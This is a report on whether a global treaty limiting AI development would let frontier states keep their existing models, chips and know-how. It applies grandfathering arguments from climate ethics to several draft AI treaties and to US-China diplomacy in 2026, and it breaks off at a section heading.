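# Grandfathering and First-Mover Entitlements under Global Limits on AI Development

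## What grandfathering is and how it arises under limits on AI

Suppose that most of the world's states sign a treaty against new AI models above a certain level of capability, and that two of them already have such models. The drafters could require those two states to delete the models or share them. If the treaty doesn't mention existing models, the two states keep theirs, while the other signatories have agreed not to build any.

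That last outcome is an instance of grandfathering, which means letting those who already have or do something continue when a new rule bars others from starting. Grandfathering is common within states. For example, a town might forbid new petrol stations on its main street but let the old one stay open. It causes more trouble between states, because there is no government above them to compensate the losers and because the advantage may be military.

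Those who benefit from a grandfather clause often say that others owe them the exemption. They are asserting a first-mover entitlement, which is a moral or legal claim to keep an advantage because one obtained it first. A negotiator who thinks this claim is worthless may still accept the clause, only because two powerful states will not sign without it.

Whether grandfathering arises depends on where the limit is set. A treaty that bans only systems nobody has built grandfathers no one, because the leading states keep their head start but the others may lawfully catch up to the limit. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress quoted by VOA, the American state broadcaster, wants both a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. If both applied worldwide, the ban would take away nothing that exists today, but the pause would leave every state with whatever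 AI it had when the pause began. Frontier states, whose developers have the most capable systems when the limit takes effect, would therefore keep much more than latecomer states, which have not reached the limited capability.

### Strong, moderate and weak grandfathering

The standard definitions come from a paper on greenhouse gases, *What is grandfathering?* (Knight 2012). Knight defined grandfathering as the view that prior emissions increase an agent's entitlement to future emissions, and then asked how much prior emissions count toward that entitlement.

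In the strong version of grandfathering, past emissions alone determine each country's share of permits. A country that produced a quarter of the world's emissions last year would receive a quarter of next year's permits for free, however poor other countries were. Knight thinks this is evidently implausible as a principle of fair distribution, since it would deny poor countries the development required to meet their citizens' basic needs. He adds that it has had little influence on policy.

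The moderate version treats past use as one reason among others, which always counts but can be outweighed. Knight's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Rich countries took on targets that were percentages of their own 1990 emissions, so a heavy emitter in 1990 could remain a fairly heavy one. But the percentages varied (92 for most, 108 for Australia, 110 for Iceland) and poor signatories accepted no limits, so past emissions were clearly not the only consideration. The European Union's emissions trading scheme was similar in its early years. Member states had to give businesses at least 95 percent of allowances free in the first phase and at least 90 percent in the second, and could auction the rest.

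Weak grandfathering uses past emissions only to break ties. If two countries have equal claims on every other ground and one permit remains, the permit goes to the country that emitted in the past. Knight sets this version aside as trivial.

He was writing about carbon, and applying his scale to AI is an inference, but it casts some doubt on the view that an exemption for existing models is a modest technical provision. In the opening case, prior possession is the only difference between the states that may have the models and the states that may not. That is the strong version of grandfathering, which Knight dismisses in a paragraph. To reach the moderate version, the drafters would have to consider at least one other factor, such as how much a state needs the capability or how safely it has handled what it has.

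### Why the arguments come from climate ethics

This literature comes from climate policy, where the problem arose first and in a very clear form. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas before the climate changes dangerously. Countries that industrialised early already use large shares of that amount, while hundreds of millions of people in other countries still lack things that have so far taken energy to provide. Any cap has to divide the total somehow, and a cap based on current use takes this inequality as its starting point.

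Governments fought over this at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) recounts how a draft that Denmark had prepared with other developed countries leaked to the press. The draft called for emissions to fall by 80 percent in developed countries and 50 percent worldwide by 2050. Developing countries calculated from population forecasts that a person in a rich country would still emit about twice as much in 2050 as a person in a poor one. Their calculation was open to dispute, but the outcry was about the principle.

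Like the developing countries, most philosophers opposed grandfathering. Bovens quotes the political theorist Simon Caney as writing that "No moral and political philosopher (to my knowledge) defends grandfathering". Those who did defend it usually argued on pragmatic grounds that the big emitters would not sign a treaty without it, and that a bad treaty was better than melting ice caps. Bovens compares this to making concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent bloodshed even though nobody thinks the terms are fair.

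Caney's remark no longer holds, because Bovens has offered a qualified defence based on John Locke's theory of property, and Knight has defended the moderate version, arguing that if both start from zero, a permit adds more to a high emitter's welfare than to a low emitter's. This report examines both arguments later because they are the best available to a frontier state that wants to base its claim on more than bargaining power.

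How well the parallel with carbon fits depends on the kind of limit. If states agreed on a worldwide total of computing power for training AI and divided it among themselves, the case would closely resemble carbon. A threshold that no new model may cross is different because there is no total to divide. One state's model above the threshold takes nothing away from other states' shares, since there are none, although it may add to the danger for everybody. Arms treaties that let some states keep their weapons may be a closer comparison for that kind of rule.

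### What a limit could restrict, and who is ahead

Most proposed limits, including the draft AI treaties, cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A limit could instead apply to AI chips, to certain kinds of research, or to deployment, meaning the release and use of finished models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers several ways the US alone might slow down: less compute, restrictions on using AI to automate AI research, and longer safety testing before release. The article points out that longer testing does not slow the growth of capabilities, because developers keep building while the public waits. A global rule requiring it would therefore let a frontier state keep extending its lead with unreleased models.

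Chips are the only item on this list that the United States already restricts against its main rival without a treaty. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the same week President Trump suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That amounts to a rolling first-mover advantage, and a global limit would apply in addition to it.

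The United States leads in frontier AI, with China second. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that, by this score, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026) gives more recent scores, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In late November, the American model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the firm's index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Ahmed thinks the lag may grow to nine months.

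Other figures make the gap look almost closed. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures need not contradict Epoch AI's, because a percentage depends heavily on the scale used. A score of 47 is 28 percent below 65, but on a scale where all good models score near the top, the same two models might differ by very little. A lag in months is more useful to a treaty drafter because it shows roughly how much later a treaty would have to come for China to have reached today's American level. On Epoch AI's average, that is seven months.

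The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. A limit could therefore preserve a lead of about half a year if it freezes models, or of roughly sixteen to one if it freezes chips. Chinese models are this close in good part because their developers learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be thirteen to fourteen months behind, and a limit that ended American releases would end some of that learning.

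Developers elsewhere do not appear at the frontier in Epoch AI's data. But open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A state can therefore run a fairly advanced model that it has no means of training. A treaty would need to define whether such a state "has" the capability, and the definition could change how dozens of states are classified.

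### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding global limit on AI development exists. The United States and China are talking about something much narrower.

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. It was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later, days before the leaders met again, the channel was still not operational (VOA, 2026). By then Bessent had also said in a speech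 that he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but that they would go on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the same summit, Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 20 November, back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details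 of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nothing firmer had followed by 3 December, when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described a fourth meeting of the year as days away.

Trump's two remarks are compatible, since a president can reject worldwide rules and still make a deal with one rival. If a limit grows out of these talks, the United States and China, the two states with the most to keep, will probably write the first draft. This is a guess, and the guardrails may turn out to be the warning channel under another name. Writing that draft would be especially awkward for China if it ended up with an exemption of its own. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson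 objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", as VOA reported, and latecomer states could quote that back at China.

American supporters of slowing down also tend to assume that the United States will keep its lead. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. A negotiator told to preserve a lead of unspecified size will ask for a grandfather clause, and will find it hard to say when the clause should end.

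The drafter of the opening treaty would first decide whether the two states would keep their finished models, their chips, or the ability to make more of both. The drafter would then ask what right, if any, the states have to keep these things, and whether that right withstands the objections from history, from need and from the power it would confer. Only after that does it make sense to set the date that separates existing capabilities from forbidden new ones, and to decide how long the exemption lasts. The conditions on the exemption come last, and they must be good enough for the states excluded from it to sign.

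## Identifying what a limit would let frontier states keep

A frontier state might keep five things under a limit: trained models, the right to run and sell them, chips and data centres, know-how, and permission to develop further. A treaty can take away one of these and leave the rest. For example, a state could keep a finished model but lose the right to run or sell it, or its engineers could know how to make more models and chips but be legally barred from doing so. Some of the five are much easier than others to give up in a way that rivals could check.

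### Four draft treaties

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties, and four of them show how differently a limit can treat what already exists. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the earliest of the four, a short text with a cap that starts at 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

Two longer drafts use the same cap and share much of their text. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later version published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt that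 could last decades.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a milder treaty. Development above a compute threshold could go ahead under audits, but an international network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable.

The three drafts with a flat cap treat existing holdings as follows.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
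|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models above the cap | Parties must prohibit possession and use | No article bans running them; further training runs stop at 1e23 FLOP | Same rule, and the commentary accepts the running of old models |
| Existing chips | Owners keep them; parties report large concentrations | Owners keep them in declared and monitored sites | Same rule, plus a possible limit on yearly production |
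| Exemptions from the cap | None in Articles I to XII | Two-thirds of a 15-member council may allow larger runs | A technical body may allow larger runs; the United States and China each have a veto |
| States that do not join | No chip or trade rule in Articles I to XII | No AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised | Same rule |

### Trained models and the right to run them

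A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. An owner can easily delete the file but would struggle to prove that nobody kept a copy. Developers have also published the weights of many models and cannot recall them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using the published ones.

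If frontier states keep their models, latecomers lack only the models whose weights remain secret, which is an advantage of about four months on Epoch AI's figures. Miotti's ban on possession removes this advantage, but it is the hardest of these rules to enforce. His Article V requires parties to report large concentrations of hardware, which might expose a company running a banned model for the public but not a ministry that had stored one on a disk.

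The right to run a model is easier to police because serving millions of users takes whole data centres. Inspectors can also effectively confine a data centre to running models by allowing only slow cables between its chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Finding out what users are doing with a model is harder. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That judgement is more than a year old, and a drafter would have to make it again for the models of 2026.

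A state can give up the right to run its models without destroying anything, so it can also resume running them within hours. If frontier states keep the right, latecomers lose the income from selling AI services and become customers of suppliers that can cut them off. Scher and colleagues mention one such cut-off, a ban on non-parties using models over the internet, as a possible further measure.

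### How an equal cap preserves a 500-fold difference

If the cap of 1e24 FLOP took effect tomorrow, some existing models would already be far above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5e26, which are about 20 and 500 times the cap. OpenAI and xAI, like everyone else, would be barred from training such models again, but they wouldn't need to because they already have them.

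Whether they could go on using these models depends on a few words. Article II of Miotti's treaty covers the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap, so both models would have to go. His abstract describes the same provision as a ban on development, and a reader who relied on the abstract would get the opposite answer. (The text has a different weakness. It counts only 32-bit operations, and developers now do much of their training in shorter formats, so on a literal reading some large models might escape the cap.)

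Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty bans training runs above the cap, but no article stops a party from running a model it trained earlier. Scher and colleagues kept this structure. Their commentary lists running old models among the permitted uses of a monitored data centre and describes keeping existing versions of ChatGPT running as legitimate. GPT-4 and Grok 4 could therefore stay in use under both of the longer drafts, provided that the data centres were monitored. Neither draft has an article that grants this exemption, so a state that wanted to challenge or defend it would have no explicit provision to cite.

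The two drafts restrict improvements to older models by counting any further training as post-training and limiting each post-training run to 1e23 FLOP. That is 0.5 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4 and 0.02 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. Neither draft caps the total across runs, however, so an owner might still improve an old model a good deal through a series of permitted runs. Runs above 1e22 FLOP do need approval, which under the later draft comes from inspectors representing the United States and China.

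A 500-fold difference in compute does not mean a 500-fold difference in ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap would match GPT-4 about 2.7 years after GPT-4's release, and Grok 4 about 5.7 years after Grok 4's release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by this rough measure a model trained at the cap could already match it. Grok 4 would keep its advantage for years, and both drafts would restrict the research that could shrink that advantage.

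A latecomer could also get a better model by downloading one than by training its own. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5e24 FLOP to train, five times the cap.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up any further lead it might have gained, but it would keep most of the lead it had when the agreement was signed, at least in models.

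### Why a model is unlike an emission right

A country that emits carbon uses up its permits and needs new ones the next year. Each new allocation can be smaller, and a cap that tightens every year gradually reduces the advantage of a heavy past emitter.

Training also uses up compute, but a developer trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies at the same time for as long as it has suitable chips. In economic terms, a trained model is part of a stock, while an emission right is part of a flow. A limit on future training restricts the flow of new models but does not reduce the stock of existing ones.

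The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because countries that industrialised early still have the factories, roads and wealth that their past emissions produced. But under a carbon cap, a poor country can build a factory as good as a rich country's if it finds a cleaner way to power it. A compute cap prevents a country from training a model as good as the leading states' models unless better algorithms let it use less compute, and the longer drafts try to block that option too.

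A limit would also make existing leading models more valuable. These models normally lose their value quickly because competitors release better ones. If nobody may build better ones, a model that would have been out of date in a year might remain among the best in the world for decades, and its owner would be protected from competition.

The stock of models is easier to deal with than emission permits in one respect. A country that gives away a copy of a model still has the model and loses only its exclusive use, whereas giving away a permit reduces how much it can emit. The objection to sharing models is that more people would then have something dangerous, and it is a serious one.

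### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest of the five to surrender and to verify. Owners can hand them over, switch them off or destroy them while inspectors watch. The standard unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Both longer drafts give parties 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

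However, the drafts require chips to be monitored, not surrendered. Private companies may still own their chips, and no article transfers any to latecomers. This matters most if the treaty fails. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 1e24 FLOP in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. By the same arithmetic, a run as large as Grok 4's would take 58 days on 100,000 chips and almost 16 years on 1,000. If the treaty collapsed, a latecomer that had complied with it would therefore start far behind.

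Unlike models, chips wear out. Scher and colleagues put their lifespan at a few years, so the advantage would fade if owners could not replace them. But under Article VI of their draft, the governing council may limit the world's yearly chip production to a level that permits "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". If each owner replaced what it had and expanded modestly, the proportions between states would stay about the same, at something like sixteen to one between the United States and China. China could veto such a limit on the council, but other latecomers would have to accept it.

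Parties may buy chips from one another fairly freely, because the drafts presume approval for such sales. Neither draft presumes approval for sales of chipmaking machines, and the later one requires a consensus of the council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Both drafts also restrict research into making better AI chips. Under the later draft, a state without an advanced chip industry would therefore need the consent of these two rivals to equip a factory, and it might break the treaty if it tried to develop the technology itself.

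States that stay out face much harsher terms. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets only parties "own or operate AI chips and manufacturing capabilities" that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so it does not outlaw every AI chip in a non-party state. Article VI adds a presumption against selling non-parties any AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sales of other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include smartphone chips, would need authorisation. MIRI expects that non-parties would then be unable to run existing high-end models at a competitive cost, so published weights would be of limited use to them.

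This rule is coercive, but it isn't grandfathering, because it applies to any state that refuses to join, however many chips that state owns. Grandfathering occurs among the states that have joined, when they are still treated differently because of what they owned beforehand.

### Know-how

A treaty can forbid engineers to use what they know but cannot take that knowledge away, so checking compliance means watching people. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors from the United States and China inside high-risk organisations. They think this is feasible because the group is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work.

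The same estimate shows how concentrated the knowledge is. It rests partly on published contributor lists for six models, which total 2,708 names. American companies (OpenAI, Google and Meta) account for 80 percent of the names, and Chinese companies for the rest. The count covers only companies that publish such lists, and some of their staff work in other countries, but it is hard to think of a third state with anything comparable.

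Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would largely freeze this distribution. It divides restricted research into controlled and banned work, and forbids parties from helping anyone with banned work by funding, teaching or publishing. Engineers in California and Hangzhou would keep what they already know, but latecomers would not be allowed to learn it from them or rediscover it. The restrictions also cover approaches to AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed them to research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and left applied work such as medical diagnosis unrestricted.

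The advantage from know-how would weaken in a long halt, as people retire and forget, and it would be of little use without chips. But know-how is the only item on the list that a frontier state could not give up even if it wanted to, so a treaty presented as restoring equality has to allow for that.

Miotti's draft has no comparable ban on research. It provides for lowering the cap as algorithms improve, and because the cap applies to possession, a lower cap would also apply to models that parties had built lawfully under the old one. Know-how could spread under this rule, but building a model early would not entitle a party to keep it.

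### Permission to develop further

Permission is purely a legal matter, so drafters can withhold it from everyone. The two longer drafts, however, each allow an authority to approve runs above the cap for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Who controls that authority changed considerably between the two drafts.

The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies sets up a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected, with a fair spread of regions. An exemption needs two-thirds of the votes, or ten, so the elected members could approve one even if all five permanent members opposed it. A single party could block an amendment to the treaty.

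The council proposed by Scher and colleagues starts with only the United States and China as members. Each can veto any decision of the technical body, including an exemption. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run above 1e22 FLOP, one percent of the cap, anywhere in the treaty area. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, and other parties may only recommend them. A latecomer would thus need the consent of its two strongest competitors for a fairly small training run, while the United States and China would each need only the other's consent.

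Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies, and argue that a small body can respond faster. The council's members would also fund the regular budget, and the council may admit others. These are reasonable points about what would work and what the United States and China might sign, but they don't show that the two states deserve the position.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which permission depends on audits of a developer's models, information security and governance. Already having a powerful model would give a developer no special right, and a latecomer that passed the audits could lawfully build a model as capable as anyone's. Frontier developers would probably pass first and could then extend their lead. Most latecomers would also depend on foreign auditors, because the institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list are in the United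 Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. On Knight's scale, this is moderate grandfathering at most, because the treaty takes safety into account and a head start helps only indirectly.

Another option is to let one international body exceed the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, to develop models above 1e24 FLOP. The articles of Miotti's treaty do not include the consortium. Under Article VI, parties promise only to negotiate over an agency that would study highly powerful AI and might lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

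A consortium exempt from the limit would take permission away from the frontier states and, if all latecomers had a say in it, would leave them no worse placed than anyone else. But its first chips and most of its first engineers would have to come from the frontier states. If those states set conditions for supplying them, they could regain within the consortium much of what they had given up.

### The typical drafting error and a test for it

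A rule against training any model above 1e24 FLOP applies equally to the parties' future conduct, but their positions differ because of what they did before the rule existed. The typical error in drafting a limit is to call such a rule equal because it names no country and refers to no past achievement.

A simple way to test whether a rule grandfathers is to look at the best thing of its kind that any party may lawfully have on the day after the rule takes effect. The rule grandfathers if a party without such a thing could not lawfully make or obtain its equal without the consent of those who have one.

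Both longer drafts fail this test for models, because they let one party run Grok 4 while barring another from training any model larger than one five-hundredth of its size. Miotti's draft passes because no party may have such a model. The result for chips is mixed. Parties can buy chips with approval presumed, but under the later draft they cannot buy chipmaking equipment unless the United States and China agree. On permission to train, the conditional treaty passes, but Scher and colleagues' draft fails because only two states approve everyone's training runs.

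The verbs in a clause are often enough to predict whether it would restrict what states already hold. A ban on training, building or acquiring does not affect existing holdings, but a ban on possessing or using does.

The test detects only legal inequality. A clause can pass it even if some states are too poor to buy 17 chips and still have none. A clause that fails may still be just, since there may be good reasons to let some states keep what others may not build. But someone has to give those reasons, and the drafters of a rule that looks equal can easily forget to.

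A limit can pass the test for models in three ways. It can forbid the use of existing models above the cap, give latecomers access to them, or let latecomers train up to the same level. Anyone who thinks the cap is necessary for safety will reject letting latecomers train. A ban on use is verifiable where a model runs at scale, but it would shut down services that many people already rely on, and the owners could secretly keep the weights. Giving latecomers access is the least disruptive option if the models are safe enough to share.

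## Testing the claim that first use gives a right to keep

A frontier state that refuses to switch off its models, share them or let others build equally capable ones needs to justify having what other states may not. The simplest justification is that it built them first. Few negotiators would rest a treaty on so bare a claim, but most legal systems respect something close to it for land, and Bovens has asked why the atmosphere should be any different. His is the most developed defence of grandfathering as a right, so it is the one to test on AI.

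### From fenced land to emission rights

Bovens starts from a simplified version of Locke's account of property. In it, some people fence off and farm parts of a commons, which here means land that nobody owns or manages and that produces very little. Locke set two conditions on what they may take. They must leave enough and as good for others, which Bovens interprets to mean that each new farm makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They must also waste nothing, so nobody may fence more land than they can put to good use.

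Under these conditions, people may take very different amounts. One wants a large farm, another a small one, and a third would rather work for wages. Eventually one more farm would leave somebody worse off. From then on, nobody may fence any more land, but existing farmers keep what they have. Some people end up with a lot of land and others with none, but Bovens doesn't think this is unfair, since every step towards it was harmless.

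He then applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere. Before industry, it could absorb a lot of greenhouse gas without harm, and nobody had much use for that capacity. Then entrepreneurs began to use it, some heavily and some lightly. Many people benefited, and at first nobody suffered. When the capacity ran short, the commons had to close. On this argument, each emitter keeps a right to emit at its past level, and anyone who wants to emit more must buy the right from someone else.

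Bovens admits that the argument in this raw form is close to laughable. But he thinks that it has some appeal for land, and that anyone who feels this appeal should be able to explain why it disappears for air.

Locke's theory is unclear in places even for land. It bases ownership on labour, and the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how much that labour lets someone own. If a private astronaut clears a place on Mars, does he own the plot, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe? Locke's condition about leaving enough for others is also open to interpretation. Hickey (2023), in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*, follows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that a taking which leaves enough and as good is certainly legitimate, but that one which doesn't may still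 be legitimate on other grounds. If every taking had to meet the condition, nobody could rightfully eat in a real shortage. Locke also held that people with no other means of survival have a right, which he called charity, to the surplus of the rich, and that the rich may not refuse them.

### Three differences between land and air

Unlike land, the atmosphere cannot be fenced. Bovens replies with the example of a lake. It is hard to keep new boats off a lake, but people who have invested in boats and nets can still have a claim to part of the catch. Because fish move, a quota may express that claim better than a section of the lake would. The atmosphere is a more extreme case, since Pittsburgh touches only a tiny part of it but uses a large amount of its capacity to absorb emissions. Bovens thinks the lack of a fence affects the form of the right but not whether the right exists.

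A more serious difference is that nobody closed the atmosphere in time. Countries went on emitting long after the harm began, at first because they didn't know about it and later because they lacked the political will to stop. Bovens compares this to farmers who plant orchards of various sizes and then learn that the water source they share cannot support so many trees. The farmers have to cut back, but he doubts that everyone in the area, including those who never planted anything, should get an equal share. He would give some weight to what each farmer had invested, especially before the water ran short. He adds that the European Union considers how much each member's economy depends on fishing when it divides its fishing quotas, rather than dividing them equally per head.

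The fishing example is weaker support than it looks. It shows what European governments agreed to, which may largely reflect bargaining. It also rests on dependence, which is a different ground from first use. A country that depends on fishing would suffer if it had to stop, even if it had started late, so this is an argument about transition costs.

The strength of a rich country's claim depends heavily on when the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions ran out. The earlier this happened, the less of its present emissions the country can trace back to innocent use. Bovens says he doesn't know the date, but he supposes that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then, which favors his argument.

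The third difference is who gets hurt. Overfishing upstream leaves fewer fish for people downstream to catch, whereas emissions flood the island state of Tuvalu, whose people suffer whether or not they ever wanted to emit anything. Bovens replies by imagining farms that spoil the countryside where people from a nearby city go to relax. The authorities might well ban new farms for the residents' sake, but he sees no reason why they should also break up the existing farms and share out the land equally. This reply matters for AI because much of the danger from another powerful model would also fall on people who had no wish to build one.

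### The last well in the desert

If emissions per head in the United States were a hundred times those in India when the commons closed, the raw argument from first use would preserve that ratio for ever. Bovens thinks this would border on "moral madness". One of his reasons, which comes from outside Locke's theory, is that considerations such as poverty, equality and general welfare can outweigh history. His other reason comes from within the theory, so a first mover who relies on Locke can't easily dismiss it.

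Bovens discusses an example from Nozick in which several people own wells and compete to sell water. Every well but one dries up, and the last owner can charge whatever he likes. According to Bovens, Nozick thought this might be acceptable if the well survived because its owner took good care of it, but not if he was merely lucky. A fair acquisition can therefore lose its protection when circumstances change.

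Bovens concludes that owners may lose their rights if they seriously violate one of Locke's conditions, but they don't have to keep meeting the conditions in full. Suppose someone turns an ugly piece of land into an orchard, to everyone's benefit. Years later, the neighbours might gain more from a public park there, but he thinks it would be wrong to take the orchard from its owner. A serious violation of one condition also makes a minor violation of the other matter more. In an acute housing shortage, for example, an owner may lose a house to squatters even if it was vacant only briefly.

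Good care strengthens an owner's claim, but only for a time. The person who saved the well through hard work can appeal to that work, but Bovens doubts that an heir who spends his days surfing in Malibu can.

He then compares two commons that close in the same way. In the first, people have kept boats on a lake since the nineteenth century. Around 1960 the lake becomes crowded, so every boat owner receives a licence and no further licences are issued. Newcomers can buy a licence from an owner, though they may have to wait a long time. Bovens finds this reasonable, because those who miss out have lost very little and can take up another hobby or drive to another lake.

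In Bovens's second case, governments notice in 1960 (a date he made up) that the atmosphere is filling, and they give each country a permit for what it already emits. The procedure is the same as in the first case, but the result is much worse. Countries without industry would have stayed poor, and so could not have bought permits. Bovens thinks this violates the continuing enough-and-as-good condition so badly that the shares have to change.

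He would therefore have negotiators weigh early investments against other factors, including the harm from emissions after the limit was passed, the needs of poor countries, and what he sees as frivolous consumption in rich countries and dirty production in poor ones. He expects the resulting shares to be "initially unashamedly unequal" and to converge steadily, while rich countries help to pay for the change. This is moderate grandfathering on Knight's scale.

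### What the critics say about first takings

Some writers had already compared past emissions to squatter's rights, which let a person become the owner of land they have used for long enough. Neumayer (2000) rejected the comparison in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. He pointed out that even Nozick accepted an appropriation only if it did not leave others worse off, and global warming clearly does.

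Bovens can answer that the first steam engine in England did not harm Tuvalu. That is true, but it defends only early emissions, and nobody can say how many of today's emissions derive from them. Neumayer, unlike Bovens, thinks the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions belongs equally to everyone, whenever and wherever they live. If so, early emitters were using other people's shares from the beginning, and a habit of doing so gives them no right to continue.

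Torpman (2016), in *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, raises the difficulty that a person who takes a large amount just before the limit is reached has done nothing wrong, while a person who takes a tenth as much just afterwards has. It is hard to believe that the timing matters so much. Nozick had noticed a related problem. Suppose Zoe is the first person for whom there isn't enough left to take. Yusuf, who took the last share, made her worse off by leaving her nothing, so his taking was wrong. But then Xavier, who took the share before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so Xavier's taking was wrong too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, back to the first.

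Torpman doesn't think this regress is fatal. Locke may have meant only that others must have enough to use, rather than enough to own. Early takers also sometimes make more available to those who come later. For example, the fuel people extracted in the past made possible the industry that now reaches much deeper oil. Whether first takers have wronged latecomers therefore depends on what latecomers can still do.

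Knight thinks the deeper problem is the assumption that first takings are the right place to start. People born after a commons has closed do not have the right to take from it, although that right seems fair because everybody has it. What they own depends largely on what they inherit, for which they deserve no credit. Knight quotes the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who holds that justice requires giving everyone the same kinds of right as those who made the "first moves". Later generations never get those rights without redistribution that undoes the effects of the early takings.

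A defender of Locke could reply that most people born into a world of private land are much better off than they would have been on an empty moor, because they have wages, shops and medicine in place of the right to fence a field. This reply seems decent as long as the substitutes are good and people can count on them, but it fails for anyone who gets neither the field nor the substitutes.

Knight also denies that emitting carbon could create an entitlement by itself. He imagines a future ice age in which more emissions would save humanity, and accepts that it might then be just to reward high emitters, but only for the good effects of their emissions. Torpman adds that a person who lights a fire to cook dinner isn't thinking of claiming part of the atmosphere, whereas a farmer knows that he is working the land. Torpman, who is Swedish, also cannot see how the emission rights of nineteenth-century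 Swedes, if they had any, could have passed to him.

### Whether making something gives a better claim than using it

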